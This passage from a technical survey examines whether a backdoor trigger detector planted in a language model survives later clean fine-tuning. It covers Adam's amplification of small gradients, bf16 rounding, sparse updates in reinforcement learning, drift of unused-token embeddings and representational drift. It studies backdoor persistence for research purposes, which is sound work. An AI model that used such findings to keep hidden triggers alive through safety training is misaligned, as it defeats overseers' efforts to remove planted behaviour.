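Adam's two moving averages start at zero, and the hats in the update rule mark versions corrected for the resulting bias. The default settings are $\beta_1=0.9$, $\beta_2=0.999$ and $\epsilon=10^{-8}$.

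Suppose that a weight receives the same gradient $g$ at every step. Then $\hat m$ equals $g$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ equals its size, so the weight moves by

$$\eta\,\frac{|g|}{|g|+\epsilon}$$

The step is almost the full learning rate unless $g$ is close to $\epsilon$ or smaller. The table gives the step as a fraction of the learning rate.

| Constant gradient | Plain gradient descent | Adam, $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ | Adam, $\epsilon=10^{-4}$ |
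|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.5 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.00000001 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |

If the gradient keeps changing sign, $\hat m$ averages out to nearly zero while $\sqrt{\hat v}$ does not, so the weight hardly moves. Adam's update depends much more on how consistent the gradient is than on how large it is.

Adam weakens some of the protection that a nearly closed gate seemed to offer. Liu and colleagues argue that backdoor neurons survive fine-tuning because their gradients are close to zero, but that is not enough with Adam. A ReLU neuron that stays shut on every input is still safe from the Adam step. But if a SiLU neuron's input is far below zero and its small gradient keeps the same sign, Adam can enlarge that gradient to nearly a full step. The same is true of the small gradients from a squared ReLU neuron's weak false alarms.

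Sharing weights with active features gives a detector some protection from Adam's amplification of small gradients. Suppose active features give a weight gradients of about $10^{-4}$ with random signs, while a constant gradient of $10^{-8}$ pushes the same weight in a direction that harms the detector. The large gradients determine $\sqrt{\hat v}$, so the small one moves the weight by 0.0001 times the learning rate per step. On its own, the small gradient would move the weight by half the learning rate per step, which is 5,000 times as far. Adam's amplification is therefore most dangerous for detectors whose weights are nearly idle and not shared with other features.

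A single false alarm can also move such a weight a long way. When a weight receives a gradient after thousands of steps without one, Kingma and Ba's formula gives a first step of about 3.2 times the learning rate with the default settings. The running average $m$ then keeps the weight moving, and the steps add up to about 32 times the learning rate, almost regardless of the gradient's size. With $\beta_2=0.95$, a common setting for language models, the total is about six times. At a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, the default settings would move the weight by almost 0.01, which is about the size of a typical language model weight. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports median weight sizes between 0.010 and 0.018 in five models.

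Weight decay changes a small weight much less than a full Adam step does. With $\lambda=0.1$, decay shrinks a weight of 0.01 by a thousandth of the learning rate per step, so one full Adam step in the other direction undoes 1,000 steps of decay. Gradient updates can therefore maintain the weight even if they oppose the decay only slightly more often than they add to it. Even rarely active features could preserve the weights they share with a detector this way.

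Adam can also change a detector's response when the gradients of the response and the training loss are at right angles. Suppose the response has the gradient $(1,-100)$ with respect to two weights, while the loss has the gradient $(1,\,0.01)$. These are at right angles, so a small step of plain gradient descent leaves the response essentially unchanged. If the loss gradient stays constant, Adam moves both weights by $-\eta$, and the response changes by $99\eta$. Under Adam, the response is preserved only if its gradient is at right angles to the rescaled update.

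How a program implements weight decay matters for the same reason. An older method, L2 regularisation, adds $\lambda w$ to the gradient before Adam rescales it. Loshchilov and Hutter showed that weights with large gradients then shrink less than under decoupled decay. An idle weight shrinks more, because $\lambda w$ is its entire gradient and Adam enlarges it to nearly a full step. In the fine-tuning example, a weight of 0.01 would lose more than half its size in 1,000 steps, compared with 0.01% under decoupled decay.

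Han and colleagues measured how far weights moved over 120 training steps. With the default $\epsilon$, weights moved distances within a factor of ten of one another, even though their gradients differed enormously in size. The default value held few of them back, because $\sqrt{\hat v}$ was below $10^{-8}$ for only 3.5% to 15.4% of the parameters in the Pythia models. Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ cut the movement of the weights with the smallest gradients by a factor of 48 to 189, but cut the movement of those with the largest gradients by a factor of less than two. Most of the harm that this change prevented came from the output embeddings of tokens missing from the new data.

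### Updates too small to store

Computers store weights with limited precision, so a small update may not change the stored number. The common 16-bit format bfloat16, or bf16, keeps only eight significant binary digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, and the computer rounds each updated weight to the nearest one. An update of 0.00001 therefore leaves the weight unchanged. Repeating the update also has no effect, however many times it happens, unless the program keeps a more precise copy of the weight.

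*Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) found that several open programs for training robot-control models keep no fp32 master copy of the weights. Rounding erased 79% to 99% of individual weight updates at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, and at least 96% at $10^{-5}$. Any update smaller than 1/512 of a weight disappears. Ordinary weight decay removes far less than that per step, so in most of these programs it has no effect, and an idle weight never shrinks.

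This kind of rounding can preserve a dormant detector, but only by blocking a lot of training. A robot model that Singh trained at a low learning rate succeeded on 5.1% of its tasks, and on 80.9% when the program kept a 32-bit copy of the weights.

Most language model training does keep a 32-bit copy of the weights. The network computes with bf16 weights, while the optimiser adds its updates to the 32-bit copy. Miahi and Belilovsky studied this arrangement in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers according to the rewards those answers receive. About 99% of the bf16 weights did not change in a typical step, even though about 99% of the gradients were not zero. At their learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, a weight of 0.01 needs roughly 13 steps in the same direction before its bf16 value changes. The small updates accumulate in the 32-bit copy, so rounding delays damage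 to a detector but does not prevent it.

### Sparse changes in reinforcement learning

Many weights keep the same bf16 value through an entire reinforcement learning run. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after such training, and counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than $10^{-5}$. This tolerance is too lenient for small weights, because neighbouring bf16 values near 0.001 are less than $10^{-5}$ apart. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) required the stored values to match exactly and found fewer unchanged weights, though in a partly different set of models.

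| Test for an unchanged weight | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Moved by at most $10^{-5}$ (Mukherjee and colleagues) | 68.5–96% | 6–15% |
| Same stored value (Zhu and colleagues) | 36–92% | 0.6–18.8% |

The two groups disagree about the cause of the sparsity. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that about 72% of the weights in one run never received an update, and they attribute this mainly to training on text the model already finds likely. In support of this, supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of its weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Zhu and colleagues argue that many of the missing updates were too small to change weights stored in bf16. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared, which would not have happened if the gradients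 had been zero.

The changes also fall in similar places from run to run, which precision alone does not explain. In one layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the sets of weights changed by five separate runs overlapped by 55% to 60%, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues then rotated or reordered some layers of another model. In those layers, the overlap between runs fell to chance, so the structure of the original model seems to influence where the changes occur.

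Training on familiar data may protect a dormant detector more than sparse updates do. On text that the model already predicts well, gradients tend to change sign from batch to batch, so Adam's steps largely cancel. Sparse updates leave a high share of weights unchanged, but Mukherjee and colleagues found changes in nearly every weight matrix except the normalisation layers. The changes to each matrix were also almost full-rank, so hardly any input direction passes through the matrix exactly as before. Sparse updates may be one reason some planted triggers outlast reinforcement learning, but a detector spread over many attention heads will usually include some of the changed weights.

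## What happens to tokens that the training data never contains?

A language model has a fixed vocabulary, and new training data may leave much of it unused. When Han and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 40 million tokens of Korean, 85,143 of the 151,936 entries in its vocabulary table never occurred. The model still keeps an output vector for each of these tokens, which it uses to calculate the token's probability of coming next. Like a dormant detector, these vectors get no examples that would correct them. They are far easier to study than a dormant detector, because each has a known place in the network and counting tokens shows which are absent.

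### The push on an absent token

Let $h$ be the final hidden state, the activation from which the model predicts the next token, and let $e_i$ be the output vector of token $i$. The token's score is $z_i=e_i\cdot h$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j)}$$

If the correct next token is $y$, the loss is

$$L=-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_j\exp(z_j)$$

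Raising any score $z_i$ increases the last term at the rate $p_i$. Raising the correct token's score also reduces the loss at a rate of 1 through the first term. Since $z_i$ changes with $e_i$ in proportion to $h$, the gradient for the output vector is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i}=(p_i-\mathbf 1[i=y])\,h$$

where the bracket equals 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Gradient descent therefore moves the correct token's vector towards $h$ and every other vector away from it. An absent token is never correct, so each prediction moves its vector by $-\eta p_i h$, and no prediction ever pulls it back.

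One such step changes the token's score in another context, with hidden state $h'$, by $-\eta p_i(h\cdot h')$. These changes add up if the hidden states have a common component, but would mostly cancel if the hidden states pointed in unrelated directions.

Plain gradient descent lowers an absent token's score very little if the token is improbable, and the effect shrinks further as its probability falls. Suppose each token's score includes a trainable bias. For an absent token, the gradient of the loss with respect to this bias is the token's probability, $p_i$. With a probability of one in a million and a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, 10,000 steps lower the bias by about a millionth. Adam lowers the same bias by about 1, because it turns a small gradient of constant sign into a step nearly as large as the learning rate. This cuts the token's odds by a factor of almost three.

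In *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, Kar (2026) proves the limiting case for sign descent, which moves every weight by the full learning rate whatever the size of its gradient. In a model with only these biases, the bias of a token that never occurs falls by exactly the learning rate at every step, however improbable the token already is. Adam behaves much the same way until the gradient approaches $\epsilon$.

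### Input vectors and tied tables

A model also has an input vector for each token, which it looks up when the token appears in the text. If the token doesn't appear, its input vector isn't used and gets no loss gradient. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) use input and output vectors to find tokens that a model has hardly seen in training, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J. The input vectors of such tokens stay near their small starting values or shrink under weight decay. Their output vectors all receive similar updates and end up pointing in similar directions. In most of the models Land and Bartolo tested, 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary was under-trained.

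The optimiser's records in the Korean runs show the same contrast. In the five models with separate input and output tables, between 35% and 51% of the input weights, but none of the output weights, had a running average of squared gradients of exactly zero when training ended.

This protection disappears if the model uses one table for both input and output vectors, which is called weight tying. Every update to an absent token's output vector then changes its input vector too. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that output gradients dominate a tied table early in training. They compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. After they fitted a linear map between the tables, the tied vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied output vectors but only 0.53 with the untied input vectors.

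A trigger may contain a token that never appears in the clean training data. In a model with untied embeddings, that token's input vector stays fixed apart from weight decay, so the detector's first layer receives almost the same signal as before. In a model with tied embeddings, the vector drifts, and the detector may stop responding to the token even if none of the detector's weights have changed.

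### A shift that changes nothing and one that does

The pushes and pulls on the output vectors are exactly balanced under plain gradient descent. The probabilities add up to 1 and there is one correct token, so

$$\sum_i (p_i-\mathbf 1[i=y])\,h=0$$

and the average output vector never moves. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, showed that Adam breaks this balance. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.9 and 100 other tokens have 0.001 each. Plain gradient descent pulls one vector with a strength of 0.1 and pushes 100 vectors with a strength of 0.001, which adds up to zero. On Adam's first step, however, every weight moves by about the full learning rate. One vector moves a full step one way and 100 move a full step the other way, so the average moves by 98% of a step.

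Later in training, Adam still enlarges the updates for rare tokens most, because the average squared gradient of a token's vector is roughly proportional to the token's frequency. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk propose Coupled Adam, which restores the balance by dividing all tokens' updates by a shared value. They trained models of up to 2.6 billion parameters with both methods. In a model with 125 million parameters, the mean of the output vectors was 82% as long as a typical output vector under Adam and 3% as long under Coupled Adam. In the largest model, the figures were 41% and 14%. The researchers suspect that weight tying causes the shift that remains under Coupled Adam.

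The common shift is not itself a form of forgetting, because moving every output vector by the same amount changes every score equally and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) therefore subtracts the average output vector after each step, which keeps the scores from growing large enough to destabilise training without changing the predictions. Kar adds that the shift matters when the input and output tables are tied, because it also moves the input vectors.

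Absent tokens lose probability only if their vectors move relative to those of tokens in the data. This happened in the Korean runs. In the three models that Han and colleagues examined, the vectors of absent tokens moved two and a half to four times as far as those of tokens that occurred at least 1,000 times. A single direction accounted for 66% to 81% of the absent tokens' squared movement, compared with 3% to 13% for the common tokens.

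The softmax gradient predicts that this direction should point away from the average hidden state on the new text. In Qwen, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual directions was 0.40, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. The prediction is far from exact, partly because Adam rescales each coordinate separately.

### How training on Korean damages English

Han and colleagues tested four model families, Pythia, Qwen, TinyLlama and OLMo, in sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained the models on Korean data with none of the original data mixed in, and measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on English and code. To find which weights were involved, they repeated the training with one group of weights frozen. If freezing a group prevents forgetting, changes in that group must have contributed to it.

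The researchers froze the output-table weights with the smallest gradients, which mostly belong to tokens that the Korean text rarely or never uses. In comparison runs, they froze the same number of weights in the input table or in the body of the network (everything between the two tables).

| Model | Forgetting prevented by freezing output weights | Input weights | Body weights |
|---|---|---|---|
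| Pythia-410M | 31% | 3% | 11% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 34% | −1% | 0% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 37% | 0% | 3% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 31% | −1% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (tied) | 51% | – | 12% |

Freezing the output weights did not reduce what the models learned about Korean. The smallest model, Pythia-160M, broke down completely at the learning rate chosen for it, but at a lower rate the freeze prevented 69% of its forgetting.

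The paper's title is too strong in placing catastrophic forgetting in the output vectors of unused tokens. Freezing body weights with larger gradients prevented between 26% and 57% of the forgetting in the five models in the table, though the models usually learned considerably less Korean as a result. A trigger detector inside the network would be among those body weights, where changes that teach the model Korean are hard to separate from changes that damage older abilities.

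They propose raising Adam's $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output table alone, which reduces a typical update there to less than a thousandth of its normal size. This prevented between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven models, again with little or no loss of learning in most runs. In Qwen, forgetting fell from 0.629 to 0.202 nats per token. Freezing the vectors of all tokens that occurred fewer than 1,000 times worked about equally well, as did updating a vector only when its token appeared in the current batch. The latter method removes exactly the updates that a token receives when it is absent, so its success is good evidence that those updates cause the forgetting.

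Forgetting also grew with longer training. In a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, it rose from 0.238 nats after 40 million tokens to 0.305 after 160 million, and the share of forgetting that the higher $\epsilon$ prevented rose from 54% to 62%.

LoRA normally leaves the output table frozen, and a Qwen model trained this way forgot 0.121 nats. When the table was trained too, the model forgot 2.820 nats, and raising $\epsilon$ for the table prevented 91% of that. The LoRA runs used a learning rate ten times that of full training, so the difference would probably be smaller at an ordinary rate.

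Models forgot more when the new data left out more of their old vocabulary. For each new corpus, the researchers calculated the share of correct next tokens in the old test text that occurred fewer than 1,000 times in that corpus. With Pythia's vocabulary, this share was 34% for mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean. Pythia-410M forgot 0.043 nats after training on mathematics, 0.080 after code and 0.657 after Korean. Part of the jump for Korean is due to a higher learning rate, which roughly quadrupled the forgetting.

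When the new data used familiar vocabulary, the output vectors mattered much less. After training on Alpaca, a set of English instructions and answers, freezing the whole output table prevented less than 3% of the forgetting in two Pythia models. Freezing the feed-forward layers prevented 28% in one and 40% in the other. Clean training on ordinary English is closer to this case than to the Korean one, so any damage to a detector would more likely occur in the model's body.

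### Why undoing the drift does not undo the damage

Han and colleagues removed different fractions of the shared movement from the absent tokens' vectors after training but never reversed more than 5% of the forgetting, which suggests that the shared movement did not cause it. When they kept the shared movement and removed the rest, forgetting grew to between 1.6 and 2.4 times its previous size.

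They conclude that the remaining movement includes adjustments that protect the model's older abilities. Their experiment supports the claim that this movement helps, but their explanation of how it arose is less convincing. These tokens were never correct during training, and the data contained no English that could have rewarded a repair. Every loss gradient pushed their vectors away from some hidden state. The helpful part could therefore be a by-product of how strongly different Korean contexts pushed on each token, rather than a response to the damage.

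Something similar could be true of a dormant detector. Two updates may happen to offset each other's effects on its response to the trigger, and reversing only one would then make the detector worse.

### Tokens that appear only occasionally

A token that occurs occasionally has a restoring force, but Adam weakens it. When the token appears, its large gradient raises the running average of squared gradients, so Adam divides the pull towards the token by a large number. During the long gap that follows, this average decays, so Adam divides the small pushes away from the token by smaller and smaller numbers.

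Kar calculates where the two effects balance for a token that appears once every $N$ steps, using RMSProp, which is Adam without the running average of the gradient itself. For long gaps, the ratio of the model's probability for the token to the token's true frequency is

$$\frac{\kappa}{2(e^{\kappa/2}-1)},\qquad \kappa=N(1-\beta_2)$$

With $\beta_2=0.95$, a token that appears every 20 steps gets 77% of the probability it should have. This falls to 22% for a token that appears every 100 steps and 3% for one that appears every 200. A smaller learning rate does not help, because it equally shrinks the updates that raise the token's probability and those that lower it. In simulations where tokens appeared at random intervals, the shortfall for rare tokens was even larger.

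Kar also trained a small language model on artificial data with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, half of which never occurred in the data. The table shows a typical probability for an unused token, calculated from the average log-probability of the unused tokens. All the methods except plain gradient descent used $\beta_2=0.95$.

| Training method | Typical probability of an unused token |
|---|---|
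| Gradient descent with momentum | 1 in 700,000 |
| Coupled Adam | 1 in 500,000 |
| AdamW, with a weight decay of 0.1 | 1 in 800 million |
| Adam | 1 in 800 billion |

Weight decay limits the drift by pulling the vectors back towards zero, which partly preserves the unused tokens' probabilities. Giving these tokens almost no probability is correct for the training data, since they never occur in it. The low probabilities do harm only if someone later uses the model on text that contains these tokens.

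In an older experiment, Yu, Song and colleagues (2022, *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*) also isolated the push by blocking it. They trained a six-layer model on Wikipedia text and split the gradient for each rare token's vector into three parts. The first pulls the vector towards contexts where the token is correct, the second pushes it away from contexts where a more common token is correct, and the third pushes it away from contexts where another rare token is correct.

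Yu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. Perplexity on rare tokens was 814 in ordinary training and 645 when they blocked only the pushes from other rare tokens. When they blocked the pushes from common tokens, it was almost ten times lower. In a larger model, a method that weakened these pushes according to each token's rarity cut the perplexity on rare tokens from 439 to 75, while overall perplexity stayed at 15.5. They trained their models from scratch on tokens that did occur, so their result concerns how well a network learns rare tokens. However, the same harmful gradient later acts on absent tokens.

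### Where a trigger detector differs

The comparison between an absent token and a dormant detector is weakest on the direction in which training pushes each one. The softmax gives every token some probability at every position, so an absent token's error signal is always positive. For an internal detector, the sign depends on whether firing would raise or lower the loss on that input, and a closed ReLU gate blocks the gradient.

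Attention also uses a softmax, but only over the tokens in the current text. A trigger token that isn't in the text gets no attention, so training does not push down its matching score the way it pushes down an absent word's output score.

The two cases also differ in what else uses the weights. In an untied model, each output vector belongs to one token and affects the loss on other tokens only through the softmax. A detector in superposition shares its weights with active features, whose larger gradients help hold those weights in place and dampen Adam's amplification. The distance that absent tokens' vectors move is therefore probably a poor estimate of how far a shared detector would drift.

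If a detector leaked a little harmful output on every input, training would steadily push that output down. For a ReLU neuron, as in the false-alarm example, the push ends when the output reaches zero. For a softmax score, there is no such stopping point. A SiLU neuron's output is lowest when its input is about −1.28, so the push would move its input towards that value and stop there. If the input started at −4, this would bring the neuron closer to firing.

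The closest match is a detector whose planted behaviour depends on words that never appear in clean training. Suppose that an English word normally scores 6 points higher than the competing French word, and that the trigger adds 10 points to the French word. If these are the only two candidates, the trigger makes the model choose French with a probability of 98%. If clean training contains no French and lowers the French word's score by 4 points relative to the English one, the trigger success rate falls to 50%. A further 2-point drop reduces it to 12%, even though the detector still adds its full 10 points. Including French text in the clean training data would largely prevent this.

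Restoring the original output vectors after training may not show whether the detector still works. Han and colleagues restored the absent tokens' vectors in a Qwen model trained with 1% of its old data mixed in. This increased forgetting by 12% early in training and by 69% at the end, because the rest of the model had changed along with those vectors. A more reliable test would measure the detector's signal inside the network on the same triggered texts before and after clean training.

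## Do weights drift in directions the training loss does not see?

An absent token loses probability because every prediction pushes its output vector away from the text's hidden states. Weights can also drift far without a steady push, because each batch moves them in a slightly different direction and these small random steps add up if nothing pulls the weights back.

Neuroscientists have observed something similar in animals, which they call representational drift. The neurons that respond to a particular smell can change over weeks, even though the animal still recognises the smell just as well. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) distinguishes drift from learning and forgetting, in which performance changes, and from fluctuations that return to an average. If a dormant detector's trigger has stopped working, a researcher who tests the model only on ordinary text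 will mistake forgetting for drift.

### Noise across and along a set of solutions

Suppose a network has three weights. The loss pulls $a$ towards its best value. Half the examples push $b$ up and the other half push it down equally hard, whatever its value, so the average loss does not depend on $b$. No example's loss depends on $c$. The table shows how far plain gradient descent typically moves each weight at a learning rate of 0.01, assuming the random pushes on $a$ and $b$ have size 1 and the loss has curvature 1 along $a$.

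| Steps | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07 | 10 | 0 |

All values of $b$ are equally good solutions. The restoring force keeps $a$ near this set of solutions, while $b$ diffuses along it in a random walk. The loss is flat along both $b$ and $c$, but only $b$ moves. Diffusion can therefore damage a detector if individual examples still produce gradients in the flat directions it depends on. Shared weights usually receive gradients from active features, so a detector in superposition probably has few weights like $c$.

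In real networks, the noise tends to be weaker where the loss is flatter. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, assume that its variance is proportional to the curvature $\lambda$ plus a small constant $\epsilon$. In a nearly flat direction, the variance of a weight's position after $n$ steps is then about

$$\gamma\,\eta^2 n\,(\lambda+\epsilon)$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the noise. In steep directions, the variance levels off at about $\eta\gamma/2$, whatever the curvature. With a learning rate of 0.01 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.001, a completely flat direction needs 50,000 steps to spread as far as the steep ones. After 5 million steps it has spread ten times as far.

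The levelling-off in steep directions has better experimental support than the diffusion in flat ones. Ignashin and colleagues started 50 training runs from the same point in a language model with 6.6 million parameters and tracked the weights along the 20 steepest directions. The variance levelled off at roughly the same value in each direction, and that value was proportional to the learning rate. They could compare steep and flat directions only in a much smaller model, where the weights kept spreading along the flat directions for the whole period measured.

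### Rotation within the space of existing inputs

*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) calculates the diffusion for a network with two linear layers. The first layer turns an input $x$ into a hidden activation $h=Ux$, and the second turns $h$ into the output $Wh$. The hidden layer has at least as many dimensions as the input. The network is trained to reconstruct its input, using one random example at a time and weight decay.

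If all the hidden activations rotate together and the second layer rotates to match, the output stays the same. The best solutions therefore form a continuous set, with one solution for every rotation. If the weights move off this set, the lengths of the hidden activations and the angles between them change, and the loss gradient pushes the weights back. Nothing reverses movement along the set, which rotates all the activations together.

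At an exact solution, no example produces a gradient along the set of solutions. Once noise moves the weights slightly off the set, later updates have a small component along it. The variance of these displacements is proportional to the learning rate $\eta$, and the squared step length contributes two more factors of $\eta$. Drift per step is therefore proportional to $\eta^3$, so halving the learning rate makes the drift per step eight times smaller.

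This noise comes only from the random choice of examples, and it rotates the activations only within the space that existing inputs occupy. If 20 input dimensions feed a hidden layer with 100, the activations do not move into the other 80. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov contrast this with isotropic noise, which has the same strength in every direction. Adding isotropic noise to the weights would move the network in every direction along the set of solutions, including those that no input uses.

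Sampling noise would not affect a trigger direction outside the occupied space, as the single-layer formula predicts. But a network in superposition may have little unoccupied space. This protection also depends on using plain gradient descent, because Adam's rescaled updates can change responses that plain gradient descent would leave unchanged.

Rotation does no harm if everything that reads the hidden layer rotates with it. In the linear network, even an input absent from training keeps its output if it is a combination of training inputs. A ReLU detector behind a closed gate can't rotate with the hidden layer, which causes readout misalignment.

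Pashakhanloo and Koulakov also found that representations of frequent inputs drift more slowly. In a large network with weak decay, their formulas imply that the representation of an input shown on half of all steps drifts about 46% as fast as the rest. A dormant trigger lacks this stabilising effect because it doesn't appear in the training data.

### Drift from ignored inputs

Part of the noise comes from inputs unrelated to the drifting representation. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) studies networks that learn to ignore some of their input. One network compresses $n$ input dimensions into a smaller hidden layer of $p$ dimensions, then reconstructs the input. It learns to keep the $p$ directions in which the input varies most and ignore the rest.

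The network can never reconstruct the ignored part of an input, so that part causes an error on nearly every example. At a solution, the gradient for the second layer is proportional to this error times the hidden activation. The weights therefore move only if an input contains both ignored directions, which cause the error, and kept directions, which produce the activation. Most inputs contain both, so the noise continues after the network has learned everything it can.

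If every kept direction has a variance of 1 and every ignored direction has a much smaller variance $\lambda_\perp$, the hidden representation of a kept input rotates at a rate of about

$$D\approx\frac{\eta^3\lambda_\perp^2}{32}\,(p-1)(n-p)$$

The rate $D$ is half the average squared angle, in radians, that the representation turns in one step. The factor $n-p$ is the number of ignored directions, and $p-1$ is the number of other directions the representation can turn towards. Doubling the variance of the ignored inputs makes the drift four times as fast.

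The formula can be used to estimate roughly how long a detector with a fixed read direction lasts. If that direction initially lines up with a kept feature, such as one of the word fragments in a trigger phrase, their average overlap after $N$ steps is about $e^{-DN}$. The detector therefore loses half its response to that feature after about $0.69/D$ steps. The table uses 50 input dimensions and 30 hidden dimensions.

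| Learning rate | Variance of ignored inputs | Steps to lose half the response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 3.8 million |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 960,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 480,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 120,000 |

Ignored inputs can contribute a lot to drift even if each one varies little. Pashakhanloo also derived the drift in a two-layer network that learns a chosen linear task with weight decay. Part of this drift occurs without any ignored inputs. But if the task uses ten input directions and ignores 990 others that each have a tenth as much variance, about 80% of the drift comes from the ignored ones, according to the formula.

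Experiments with handwritten digits fit the theory. Pashakhanloo reduced the images to 20 dimensions and varied the width of the hidden layer. Drift first increased with the width, because a wider layer has more room to rotate, and then fell to zero at a width of 20, when the network no longer had to ignore any of the input. Drift also depended on ignored inputs in a small nonlinear network trained to output a position on a ring. Its hidden neurons changed their preferred positions faster when those inputs varied more.

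A language model also makes errors it can never eliminate, because text is never fully predictable. Each error produces a gradient, so the same kind of drift seems likely. But the formulas assume linear networks, small learning rates and plain gradient descent, so they are not suited to predicting how fast a language model would drift.

### Noise with a preferred direction

Diffusion is a good description only if all the solutions are equally noisy, as the rotations in the two-layer network are. Otherwise noise also moves the weights systematically. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, treat training on small random batches as if it minimised

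$$L(\theta)+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla L_B(\theta)\rVert^2$$

where $L_B$ is the loss on one batch. Among solutions with the same average loss, training then favours those at which the batch gradients are smallest.

A network with two weights shows what this can do to a detector. Its hidden value is $w_1x$, its output is $w_2w_1x$, and the correct answer is $x$ plus random noise. Any two weights whose product is 1 are equally good. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the gradients are smallest when both weights are 1. One step on an input $x$ with an error $e$ multiplies the difference between the squared weights by exactly $1-\eta^2e^2x^2$:

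$$w_1^2-w_2^2\;\longrightarrow\;(1-\eta^2e^2x^2)\,(w_1^2-w_2^2)$$

Suppose $w_1$ starts at 4 and $w_2$ at 0.25, with a learning rate of 0.01 and an average $e^2x^2$ of 1. After about 14,500 steps, $w_1$ has fallen to 2 and $w_2$ has risen to 0.5. The output is as accurate as before, but the hidden value has halved. A dormant detector that reads the hidden value and has a threshold at half that value's original size is about to stop firing.

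When Xu and colleagues removed batch noise by using the full dataset at every step, the movement stopped, which confirmed that the noise drives it. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) gives general equations for motion along a set of solutions under any pattern of noise, and builds on a proof that random errors in the labels push a network towards flatter solutions. None of this theory predicts whether the favoured solutions will keep a dormant detector. But because the movement is systematic, it can matter far more than diffusion over a long run.

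### Python constructs over two trillion tokens

Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, looked for drift in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming. Wilam tracked 169 Python constructs, such as the keyword "for", the function "len" and the list comprehension, across 35 checkpoints saved between 4 billion and 2 trillion tokens of training, all at the same learning rate.

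For each construct, Wilam compared how strongly every feed-forward neuron responded to the construct and to the same word elsewhere, for example in a comment. The 5% of neurons with the largest difference, 7,373 out of 147,456, count as the construct's carriers. Only 84% of the carriers were the same across two sets of test prompts run on the same version of the model, so 16% turnover is measurement noise. The table gives the turnover beyond that 16%.

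| Training steps between versions | First measurement | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54%, at 4 billion tokens | 19%, just before 84 billion |
| 20,000–30,000 | 40%, at 84 billion | 30%, near the end |
| 50,000–100,000 | 53%, at 84 billion | 35%, near the end |

Turnover slowed throughout training, but the carriers did not detectably settle for any of the 169 constructs. Wilam tested the method by adding artificial settling to the measurements. The method detected more than 99% of abrupt stops but no gradual ones that began at 1 trillion tokens or later, so some constructs may have been settling slowly towards the end of training.

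Behaviour barely changed over the same period. For 16 of the constructs, Python's grammar largely determines what comes next at certain positions, and Wilam tracked the loss at those positions in 24 series. From 84 billion tokens onwards, the loss stayed flat in 20 of the series and rose in four.

To find out which neurons the model depended on, Wilam compared the damage from removing the neurons that carried these 16 constructs with the damage from removing the same number of random neurons.

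| Carriers removed | Tokens seen by the model | Extra loss compared with random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Current ones | 4 billion | 0.06 nats |
| Current ones | 84 billion | 0.25 nats |
| Current ones | 2 trillion | 0.40 nats |
| Those from 84 billion tokens | 2 trillion | 0.14 nats |

The last figure has a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.42, so the old carriers may have mattered no more than random neurons. By then, only 14% of them were still carriers, and the model had come to depend more on its current carriers.

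Of the neurons that left a construct's carrier set, 57% later returned, compared with 17% of similar neurons that had also been outside the set. Half of the absences lasted no more than 10,000 steps. But the whole set never returned at the same time. Wilam describes a lasting pool of suitable neurons from which the model uses a changing sample.

The weights moved in a similarly restricted way. If every step moved a weight by the full learning rate $\eta$ in a random direction, after $n$ steps the weight would be about $\eta\sqrt{n}$ from where it started. With OpenCoder's learning rate of 0.0003, that is about 0.047 after 25,000 steps. In the one layer that Wilam measured, the weights moved about 65% of this distance early in training and 30% late in training. Successive steps increasingly cancelled out, as if the weights were confined to a slowly shrinking region. Even so, 30% of the distance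 is about 0.014, as large as a typical weight in the language models that Miahi and Belilovsky measured.

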